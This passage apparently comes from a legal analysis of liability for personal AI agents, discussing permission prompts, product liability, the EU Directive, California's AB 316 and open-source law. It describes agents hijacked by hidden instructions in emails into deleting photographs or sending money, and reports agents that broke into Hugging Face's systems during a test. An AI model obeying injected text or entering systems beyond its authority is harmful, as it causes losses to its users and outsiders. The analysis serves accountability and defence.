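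People's behaviour looks worse than their survey answers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

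An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and Anthropic has since made it the default in place of prompts. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than Nina did. *"Shall We Approve?"* tested automatic approvers that did much worse than Anthropic's check, perhaps because the dangerous commands in its tests were harder to recognise. Still, Anthropic's study is large, and even a household several times more careful than these testers would approve most dangerous commands.

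Anthropic also warned that the check "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The warning is honest, but the advice returns the riskiest decisions to the reviewers who did so badly in the test.

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve more and also intervene more. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead step in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise a programming job, but it doesn't work for a payment that goes through in a second, before the user can step in.

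The closest evidence about ordinary consumers, as opposed to developers, comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

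The 34 people who saw a prompt for every action approved the seven excessive actions 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the rate was about 32%. Another 44 people saw prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. They approved 46.1% of the excessive ones, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful.

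A third group of 35 people first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They did worst, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approving 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the others. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison between groups a little weaker. The result fits the law's distrust of consent, because people who said they wanted to decide each case then approved most of the excessive actions.

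Permission prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. They split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly among four interfaces and had each volunteer judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

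| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the owner's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

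The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The much larger fall from the first row to the last is relevant to the third element of the claim. If the best prompt had replaced the ordinary one, unsafe approvals would have fallen by 56%. An expert could therefore testify that an adequate prompt would more likely than not have stopped a user who approved an unsafe action under the ordinary one, though 56% is only slightly more than half and the groups were small. The best prompt also took 33 seconds to answer, which would use up nearly all of the $30 saving in the worked example of confirmation gates.

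The evidence on inattention weakens both the maker's argument that Nina accepted the risk by clicking and her argument that a better notice would have saved the photographs. It most strongly supports the design claim, since a company that knows people approve nearly everything can't reasonably rely on approval as its main safeguard.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes and should check its work. Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court issued a temporary injunction against most of these claims (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Agent companies are likely to make the same argument about checking AI's work.

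Google argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves. The judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The summary was understandable on its own, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check the sources, since people want a summary so they don't have to read them.

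That last reason applies well to personal agents, since people don't pay $20 a month for an assistant whose every action they have to check. The argument about checking is weaker for an agent, because a reader can check a false summary before acting on it, while the Harlans could check the payment only after the money had gone. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, extends the reasoning to agents that make purchases, and asks why anyone would trust a payment company's agent if the company won't take responsibility for purchases the customer didn't want.

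The rest of the ruling applies less well to the Harlans. They were customers who had seen a notice, whereas the publishers were outsiders who had never agreed to anything, like Scott Shambaugh when an agent attacked him in a blog post. The publishers also wanted to stop false statements, while the Harlans want compensation for an act, which falls under a different branch of law. And since the judges stressed that the summary carried no hint that it might be unreliable, a company that prominently displays such a warning could try to argue that its case is different. The ruling was provisional, and Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

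### Dangers found after the sale

A maker may learn of a danger only after people have bought the product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors discovered soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that the power brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair any car that came in but didn't tell the owners. A mechanic who forgot that one such car had no brakes drove it into a colleague and crushed his leg. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that the company should have warned owners promptly.

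Many states now recognise some duty of this kind, though some limit it to defects that existed at the time of sale. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning that they can act on;
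- the risk is great enough to justify the cost.

A car maker may struggle to meet the second and third conditions after a car has changed hands twice, but a company hosting an agent has an account for every user and can warn them all within hours at almost no cost. If it learned on Monday that hidden text in emails was triggering payments, and the Harlans lost their money on Friday, it would have little excuse for not having warned them.

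The OpenClaw project has no list of its users, but it can reach those who install updates. An update in August 2026 deactivated older "always allow" approvals for commands that weren't tied to a particular folder, so owners had to approve them again. A similar update could cancel an unlimited payment approval and explain why, but owners who never update would miss it.

German courts go further and expect manufacturers to keep watching their products in use. In a 1986 case over the death of a Honda motorcyclist, the Federal Court of Justice held that this duty can extend to dangers created by another company's accessories, such as the handlebar fairing in that case. A third-party skill for an agent is a close equivalent, at least where the agent's maker promotes the catalogue that lists it.

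Without a formal recall, such a warning usually goes out by letter or email. Email would be a bad choice for the Harlans because the agent reads the family's inbox and might archive the warning before Nina sees it. Fraudsters could also copy the format and hide their own instructions in it. A better notice would appear in the app, and payments would stay off until Nina answered it.

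## Foreseeable misuse, outside attackers and the user's own fault

A company sued over the Harlans' photographs would blame Nina, who chose "always allow", and the fraudster who wrote the email. Its lawyers might call both acts misuse, a word that covers three different situations.

- Deliberate misuse: the owner tells the agent to do something harmful.
- Loosened safeguards: the owner gives the agent more access than it needs, or turns a protection off, and the agent then makes a mistake.
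- Hijacking: a stranger takes control of the agent, usually by prompt injection.

The Harlans' case combines loosened safeguards with hijacking. Writers also use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. An article in Lawfare applies it to people who trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, which is deliberate misuse because the person typing wants the result.

### An owner who orders the harm

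Suppose Nina's nephew Dean borrows her laptop and tells the agent to send forty neighbours invoices for a street repair that never took place. Several of them pay. Dean has committed fraud and must repay them, but it is less clear whether the agent's maker owes them anything.

American manufacturers have to account for foreseeable misuse, as well as proper use, in their designs and warnings. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend. Maryland's highest court let a jury decide whether the maker should have warned that the cologne was flammable. It was enough that the maker could foresee someone bringing cologne near a flame, even if it could not foresee this particular accident.

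Courts are more reluctant to hold manufacturers liable when the misuse is a serious crime. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner sued makers of the kind of fertiliser the bombers used. The owner cited earlier bombings with similar material, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack.

An agent company would make the same argument about Dean. The comparison is imperfect, because the bombers had to turn the fertiliser into an explosive themselves, while Dean typed one sentence and the agent did the rest. Agents already refuse some openly dishonest requests, so the neighbours could propose an agent that refuses such requests as the reasonable alternative design. No court appears to have decided whether an agent is defective for carrying out an obvious fraud.

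A criminal case against the company would be harder still. According to an analysis on Just Security, generative AI has so many lawful uses that it is difficult to show its providers intended an unlawful one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*.

In Europe, a manufacturer's liability under the Directive is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to the damage. If a court found the agent defective, Dean's crime would not be a defence. But the neighbours lost only money, which the Directive does not cover, so they would have to rely on national law.

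Sometimes the owner gives a lawful instruction and the agent chooses unlawful means. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends and whose AI launches other agents to copy protected material. The request is too general to show that the user wanted anyone to break the law. Since nobody ordered the harm, a court would do better to look at what access the user had granted and what limits the developer had built in.

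### Broad permissions and disabled safeguards

Suppose instead that no fraudster writes to the Harlans. Nina asks the agent to "clear out the old holiday stuff", meaning last year's packing lists. It deletes the photographs without asking her, because she chose "always allow" for file changes.

The company could argue that she had altered a safe product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a design that someone else had substantially changed, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

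Six years later the same court limited that rule in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, which involved a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. A manufacturer that deliberately builds a product to work without its safety feature may still be liable when someone uses it that way. "Always allow" is much more like the detachable guard, since the company designed the button into the product. An owner who rewrites a program's code to remove a check is more like the employer in *Robinson*.

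The European rule is more favorable to Nina. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the Directive's preamble includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who clicks through permission prompts at the end of a long day looks very similar.

Her carelessness could still reduce what the family receives. Most American states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the claimant's damages are reduced by the claimant's percentage. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), a Texas rancher died when his pickup rolled backwards and pinned him to a gate. The jury found the transmission defective, but the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a 50% reduction because he had left the truck without taking basic precautions,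 such as setting the parking brake. The court added that consumers have no duty to discover or guard against a hidden defect.

By that reasoning, Nina was not at fault for failing to realise that her agent might confuse a stranger's words with hers. Giving it unlimited power to delete files is closer to leaving the brake off, if the screen made clear what she was granting. She could answer, with evidence, that almost everyone approves these prompts. That would help her, but a jury may still decide that a common habit is careless.

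The effect of the user's share of fault depends on the state. In California, a claimant who is 60% at fault still recovers 40% of the loss, while in Texas anyone more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. Maryland still follows an older rule under which any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim. A careless user's recovery there could therefore depend on whether the agent counts as a product.

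The Directive allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, and leaves the amount largely to national law. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A family that had dismissed such an update for months would be more likely to lose compensation than one that had only clicked "accept" on the setup screen.

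### Does the fraudster's crime break the chain?

In the original case, the company would argue that the email was a superseding cause, a later act so independent of the company's conduct that the law no longer holds the company responsible. A stranger's crime can be a superseding cause, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the design unsafe.

In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), a customer at a Reno casino pushed an entertainer who was wearing an oversized mask of George Bush, and the mask's weight strained his neck as he fell. He sued the maker for leaving out a supporting harness. The trial judge dismissed the claim because of the push, but the Supreme Court of Nevada revived it, since a jury could find that the maker should have expected someone to push a performer wearing a mask of the president.

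The Harlans would say that makers of agents expect hidden instructions at least as much. OpenClaw's security guide describes the problem. Google (2025) described to a House committee training Gemini against automatically generated attacks of this kind. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) lists agent hijacking among the reasons institutions are slow to adopt agents.

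Past incidents also help the family's case. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that only the first company whose agents broke into outside systems could plead ignorance. Kajunju was discussing criminal knowledge, but the argument is stronger for negligence, where the claimant only has to show that the company should have known. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

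The company has a serious argument that knowing about a crime does not make a maker responsible for every instance of it. In 1986 Diane Elsroth died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Seven people in the Chicago area had died the same way in 1982, so the manufacturer knew of the danger. A federal judge still ruled for the manufacturer, because its packaging exceeded the regulators' requirements and no package could be completely tamper-proof. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection either, and Google called defence against it "an ongoing process".

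The company can also use the family's evidence against them, arguing that if everybody knows about prompt injection, Nina knew about it when she connected her card. This reply is weaker, because a security guide is evidence of what its publisher knew but little evidence of what a household that never opened it knew.

The family has the stronger argument on causation. The Tylenol ruling depended mainly on whether the product was defective, and the manufacturer won because its precautions were very good. A company that kept no copy of deleted files and paid new payees immediately could not claim that. It should focus on proving that its safeguards were reasonable, because white text in an email is too familiar to count as an extraordinary event. An attack that nobody had seen before might count as one. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of attack.

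This dispute hardly arises under the Directive. A manufacturer's liability stays the same when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in its product, a situation the preamble specifically mentions. The family must still prove that the vulnerability made the agent less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

### Paying the share of someone nobody can find

Even if the company stays in the case, a jury may put much of the blame on the fraudster. Suppose a recovery firm can restore the photographs for $3,000, and the court treats the files as property. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the fraudster, 30% to Nina and 20% to the company.

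| Rule | What the company pays |
|---|---|
| Texas: a defendant with half the fault or less pays only its own share | $600 |
| California: defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as repair bills | $2,100 |
| EU Directive: no deduction for the fraudster, and a 30% deduction for Nina | $2,100 |

On the same findings, the family recovers three and a half times as much in California as in Texas, where juries can assign fault to an unknown criminal. The American Law Institute's 2000 Restatement on dividing liability recommends a result like California's when the defendant failed to protect the claimant against the specific crime that occurred. The underlying reason, according to a statement by Mackenzie Arnold published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, is that attackers often cannot pay, so liability should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims.

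The recommendation makes sense for agents because, without it, a company that left out a safeguard against fraud would owe less the worse the fraudster's conduct was.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

An agent company might also try to blame the agent. California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act is three paragraphs in the state's Civil Code.

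Paragraph (a) of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A personal agent easily fits this definition. Under paragraph (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

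Paragraph (c) preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and anyone else's comparative fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The company could still argue that a confirmation gate would not have helped, that nobody could have expected this attack, or that Nina and the fraudster were mostly to blame. But it could not offer as a defence that the model deleted the folder autonomously.

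The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill took less away from defendants than their opposition suggests. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and "narrow" seems right, because the claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect. The lost defense was also of little use, since a maker that says its product acted alone is usually admitting that the product caused the harm. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes much the same view when he calls an agent a tool.

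The difficult cases will involve unpredictability. A defendant cannot argue that the AI acted by itself, but paragraph (c) allows evidence on foreseeability, and the argument that no reasonable developer could have predicted the output sounds like such evidence. Competent lawyers will word the defense the second way. No published appellate decision appears to have settled how to tell the two arguments apart.

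Paragraph (b) covers people who used an AI as well as those who built it, so it could apply to Nina. If her agent harmed a neighbour, she could not defend herself by saying the agent had acted on its own.

### Hacking laws and the missing intent

Negligence and product liability do not require intent to cause harm, but criminal hacking laws mostly do. This difference matters when agents cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI launched took part, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

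Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the same hearing on 30 September. According to CyberScoop, he told senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Prosecutors would struggle to bring charges over what the agents did, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires intentional access without authorisation, and nobody at the company had told the agents to break in.

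Ohm said that state negligence and product liability claims, and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices, might already apply, and praised the common law (law that judges develop case by case) as "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he wanted clearer legislation to avoid years of confusing rulings. His proposals included letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and strict liability for serious physical injury or death, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a bill covering reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users.

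Other lawyers think the existing statute may reach further. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note that it already allows some civil suits, and that a company that disabled safeguards could fall under its provision on reckless damage. That provision still requires the initial access to be intentional, so it only partly answers Ohm. Alston & Bird (2026) suggest that wilful blindness, or deliberately choosing not to find out, can stand in for knowledge, but in July they knew of no cases on criminal hacking by autonomous agents.

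A suit filed the day before the hearing may provide one under state law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

The intent requirement is easier to meet when a company means its agent to enter a particular site. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to Amazon accounts at its users' request, and in March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked it because Amazon had not agreed, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). By June the case was on appeal. If the ruling stands, some of an agent's ordinary errands will be unlawful even with its owner's permission.

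Hacking law offers the Harlans little. The company did not intend the deletion. The fraudster did, but researchers at the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab explain that hacking has traditionally meant breaking into a computer by getting past its security, and tricking a machine may not count. The fraudster still committed fraud, but that is of little use when nobody can trace them. Ohm's proposed strict liability would not help either, because nobody was injured.

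### People who never chose the agent

Bystanders can sue the maker of a defective product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft apparently fell out and the car hit another vehicle. The Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to the people in the other vehicle, reasoning that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect what they buy. The Directive also protects anyone who suffers covered damage, whether or not they bought the product.

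Outsiders never agreed to the contract terms, so the terms don't bind them, and they aren't responsible for the user's mistakes. If the hidden paragraph makes the Harlans' agent forward the email to Nina's aunt Ruth, and Ruth's own agent then deletes her family photographs, Nina's choice of "always allow" would not count as Ruth's own fault. Under the Directive, Nina would be a third party to Ruth's claim, so the company whose agent forwarded the email could not use Nina's carelessness to pay Ruth less. Ruth could also sue Nina for negligence, though no court appears to have decided how much care an agent's owner owes to people in the address book.

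Most harm to outsiders will be harder to compensate. If the hijacked agent instead writes "Can you lend me $600 until Friday?" from Nina's account and Ruth sends the money to the fraudster, her loss is purely financial. Product liability doesn't cover such losses in either system, and American negligence law usually doesn't either. Her best chance of recovering the money is through her bank.

Spam is an even harder case. When Chris Boyd's agent flooded his contacts with messages, it wasted a little of their time and annoyed them. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The Supreme Court of California held that this was not a trespass against the company's computers, because the messages had neither damaged nor impaired them. Boyd's contacts would have the same difficulty showing harm to their devices, although some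 American statutes allow damages for certain unwanted texts.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the broader question of whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence law normally leaves the remaining risk with the victim. This is easier to accept when the victim is the agent's owner, who gets some benefit from it, than when the victim is Ruth, who gets none.

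### The likely split

The table below applies these rules to four versions of the hosted-agent case. It assumes that the agent counts as a product and that, wherever the maker pays, the family or Ruth can prove a defect and the law allows compensation for the loss. Any division of the loss between Nina and the maker is a forecast.

| What happens | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays under EU law | What no court appears to have decided |
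|---|---|---|---|
| Dean orders false invoices | Dean | Dean, under national law | Whether an agent that does not refuse an obvious fraud is defective |
| Nina chooses "always allow", and the agent misreads her request and deletes the photographs | The maker and Nina, with more on Nina if the prompt was clear | The maker, less a possible reduction for Nina's fault | Whether choosing a permission the maker offers is carelessness |
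| The hidden text makes the agent delete the photographs | The maker, less Nina's share and, in some states, the fraudster's | The maker, less a possible reduction for Nina's fault | Whether prompt injection can break the chain of causation |
| The forwarded email leads to the deletion of Ruth's photographs | The maker and possibly Nina, with the fraudster's share again depending on the state | The maker, with no reduction for Nina's fault; possibly Nina too, under national law | What care an agent's owner owes to outsiders |

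If the Harlans use the free agent, Nina could be the only person Ruth can realistically sue, because the fraudster has vanished and the volunteer project that made the agent may owe nothing.

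## Open-source agents and who counts as the manufacturer

The Harlans got their agent, OpenClaw, for free. Peter Steinberger wrote the first version, volunteers added to it, and a foundation now publishes it. Strict liability developed around businesses that sell goods, so the family has to show that someone in this group should be treated as a manufacturer, or find another defendant.

OpenClaw is open-source software. Its authors publish the source code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell it. The licence supplies the software "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability for any damage.

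### Volunteers and the business of selling

The 1998 Restatement imposes strict liability on anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". The commentary to the 1965 version exempts a housewife who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam, because she isn't in the jam business. A programmer who puts a weekend project on GitHub is in much the same position.

A company can still be strictly liable for a product it gives away, though, because the 1998 Restatement also covers people who hand out a product to promote its use or some other commercial activity. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), the Supreme Court of Texas applied strict liability to a company whose free sample of a hair product had injured a woman, since the company expected to profit from later sales. By that reasoning, the free tier of Meta's Muse would be treated the same as the $20 tier.

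Steinberger's repository in November 2025 resembles a one-time sale of homemade jam, and a free tier resembles a free sample of a hair product. The foundation is somewhere between them because it distributes OpenClaw regularly, on a very large scale and with paid staff, but sells nothing. No court appears to have decided whether a charity that gives away software is in the business of distributing it.

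A person can be liable for negligence without running a business. Under the 1965 Restatement, someone who gives away or lends a thing they know to be dangerous must take reasonable care to warn users who are unlikely to notice the danger. OpenClaw's candid security guide would be a good defence to a claim of failure to warn. A claim about the default settings, which let the agent run commands without asking, would be harder to answer. Even so, a court might hesitate to say that a person who publishes code for free owes a duty to everyone who downloads it.

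The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers of non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary carelessness in their volunteer work. It does not protect the organisation, its paid staff, or volunteers on projects with no non-profit behind them. OpenClaw was such a project during its first, most chaotic months.

### Whether the disclaimer binds a stranger

American courts enforce open-source licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that an author who gives code away can still sue people who copy it in breach of the licence's conditions. But that case concerned a programmer who reused the code, whereas a family that runs a program may never have agreed to any licence terms.

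*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) is closer to the Harlans' position. People had downloaded a free program from a web page that mentioned the licence only below the download button, where they had no reason to scroll. A federal appeals court held that the licence terms didn't bind them. Anyone who installs OpenClaw by pasting one line into a command window could argue the same, unless the setup screens showed them the terms. If Nina accepted the terms, the disclaimer would probably defeat an ordinary negligence claim for the photographs in many states, but usually not a gross negligence claim.

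Her aunt Ruth is in a much better position, because she never obtained a copy and the licence is addressed to people who do. Courts have long been reluctant to let a buyer's contract bind someone else. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Helen Henningsen was driving a car her husband had bought when the steering failed. Fine print on the back of his contract limited the buyer's remedy to replacement parts. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce the clause and let her sue.

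Some people have had OpenClaw on their computers without knowing it. Warren McHugh, a board member of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, describes how attackers published a tampered version of Cline, a programming assistant, that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours and reached an estimated 4,000 machines. No theory of contract would bind the owners of those machines to OpenClaw's licence. They would still have trouble suing OpenClaw's developers, because the attackers had used an ordinary copy of the program and the fault lay in Cline's distribution.

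### The exclusion in the European Directive

The European Union's Directive expressly excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. According to the preamble, contributing code doesn't count as putting a product on the market. Neither does posting the program on an open repository, unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity. In principle, the same goes for supply by a non-profit organisation.

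Open-source software comes back within the Directive if the supplier charges for it, or requires personal data and uses that data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that publishes all of its agent's code could therefore still be liable if the agent sends it data on a family's shopping habits for advertising. The Directive also covers products supplied free in a business context, for example as part of a sponsoring campaign.

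Where the Directive does not apply, the Harlans would depend on national fault-based liability law, which may not help them much. Many German lawyers treat a free open-source licence as a gift, and under the German Civil Code a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence.

Liability changes when a company builds free software into something it sells. Suppose the $20 agent is a renamed copy of OpenClaw, and the photographs disappear because a volunteer made a mistake in the permission check. The company, not the volunteer, is liable, as though its own staff had made the mistake. American law is similar. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that a car maker couldn't escape strict liability by blaming a supplier or a dealer for a defect in the finished car.

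Even a free setup usually includes one part that somebody sells. Here the family pays an AI company for the model, and the Directive treats that company as a manufacturer. The Harlans could argue that a model that follows instructions in white text in a stranger's email is less safe than the public may expect. The company would answer that it supplied only text, and that OpenClaw's harness let that text delete folders. This is a decent answer because the same model does no such damage in a chat window, but it is weaker if the company advertises the model as suitable for running agents.

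### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act on 23 October 2024, the same day as the Directive. The Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It doesn't provide compensation, but a breach of the Act could help a family like the Harlans win, because it can trigger the Directive's presumption of a defect. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, though the duty to report attacks began in September 2026.

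According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's guidance the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that runs remotely and that users merely visit. An agent available only through a web browser would therefore be a product under the Directive but generally not under the Act. The Harlans' hosted agent would fall under both, because it reaches the laptop through an app. The company's servers would count as part of that product if the company designed the software on them and the app couldn't perform its function without that software.

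The mismatch is reversed for source code, which the Act treats like any other software but the Directive excludes. OpenClaw is distributed as a package that installs and runs, so a court would probably treat it as more than source code, but a company that licensed raw code to another business might fall outside the Directive.

Free software that nobody places on the market is outside the Act's main rules. The Act also adds a role that earlier product law lacked, the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. According to the European Commission, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report attacks and serious incidents. Authorities can order a steward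 to correct its failings but can't fine it.

OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual can't be a steward, and names the Apache and Eclipse foundations as very probable stewards. Under these rules, a lone developer's project has no duties, but it gains a few if the developer sets up a foundation for it.

### Donations, sponsors and paid support

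Almost every successful free project receives money from somewhere, but only some kinds of money make it commercial. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), published as a draft in March, uses worked examples to show which kinds do.

| Arrangement | Does it place the software on the market? |
|---|---|
| A link for voluntary donations | No |
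| Security updates only for people who donate | Yes |
| Optional training or consultancy, sold separately | No |
| A paid edition that comes with technical help | Yes |
| A company pays the developer to add a feature that everyone then gets free | No |
| A free app through which the publisher sells other services | Yes |
| A free app that requires users to accept tracking for advertising | Yes |
| A non-profit's browser that earns money from search engines and spends all of it on the non-profit's aims | No |

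The Commission approved the final text on 27 July. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that its treatment of donations, separately sold support and personal data is unchanged. A donation link does not make a publisher a manufacturer, even when donations exceed the project's costs, unless the donations are in practice a price. A publisher that offers both a free and a paid version is the manufacturer of the paid one. If the publisher is a company, it is also the steward of the free version, but an individual has no duties for it.

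Orrick calls this guidance adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains that formal adoption has to wait for the translations. Either way, the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the draft says it doesn't apply to other EU laws. A judge deciding a claim under the Directive might still find it useful, since both laws depend on whether an activity is commercial and their preambles have similar passages about non-profits.

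### OpenClaw's foundation and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 OpenClaw became an American non-profit with charitable status. Its announcement lists ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, and commits the foundation to keeping the MIT licence. The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. OpenAI is another major donor and also supplies computing for the models and a security tool for checking the code.

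On these facts, the foundation is almost certainly a steward under the Act, because it publishes the software, employs people to maintain it, and expects companies to build on it. It is probably not a manufacturer under the Act or the Directive, because it charges nothing and American charities of this type may not distribute their earnings to private owners. If the free release deleted the photographs of a family in Lyon, the family would have no product liability claim against the foundation.

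It is harder to say whether OpenAI counts as a manufacturer. Steinberger wrote on steipete.me in February that he was joining the company, that it already sponsored the project, and that it had promised to let him devote time to it. He now leads OpenAI's Claw Labs team, which works on shared improvements to the product. Yet the foundation announced that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones".

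Sponsorship alone wouldn't make OpenAI responsible under the Act. But according to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, free software is the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. A claimant could argue that an OpenAI employee has that control as part of his job. If so, the free program would resemble the app through which a publisher sells other services, because OpenClaw users need a model and OpenAI sells access to models.

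The argument that OpenAI counts as OpenClaw's manufacturer would probably fail in Europe today, because the foundation publishes the releases, other companies' models also work with OpenClaw, and both sides have promised to keep the project independent. The argument would be stronger if OpenClaw began steering users towards OpenAI's models, or if Claw Labs began deciding what went into each release.

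In the United States, the Harlans could try a simpler claim against OpenAI, because an employer is liable for an employee's negligence within the scope of the job, whether or not it sells anything. If OpenAI pays Steinberger partly to run OpenClaw, and he carelessly approved the unsafe default, OpenAI could owe the family compensation. The case would depend on employment contracts and internal messages that outsiders haven't seen.

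A donor with no say over releases faces little risk of liability unless it vouches for the software. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing the shoes carelessly, even though it had neither made nor sold them. A company that tells consumers it has made OpenClaw secure would take a similar risk.

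### Who answers for a skill

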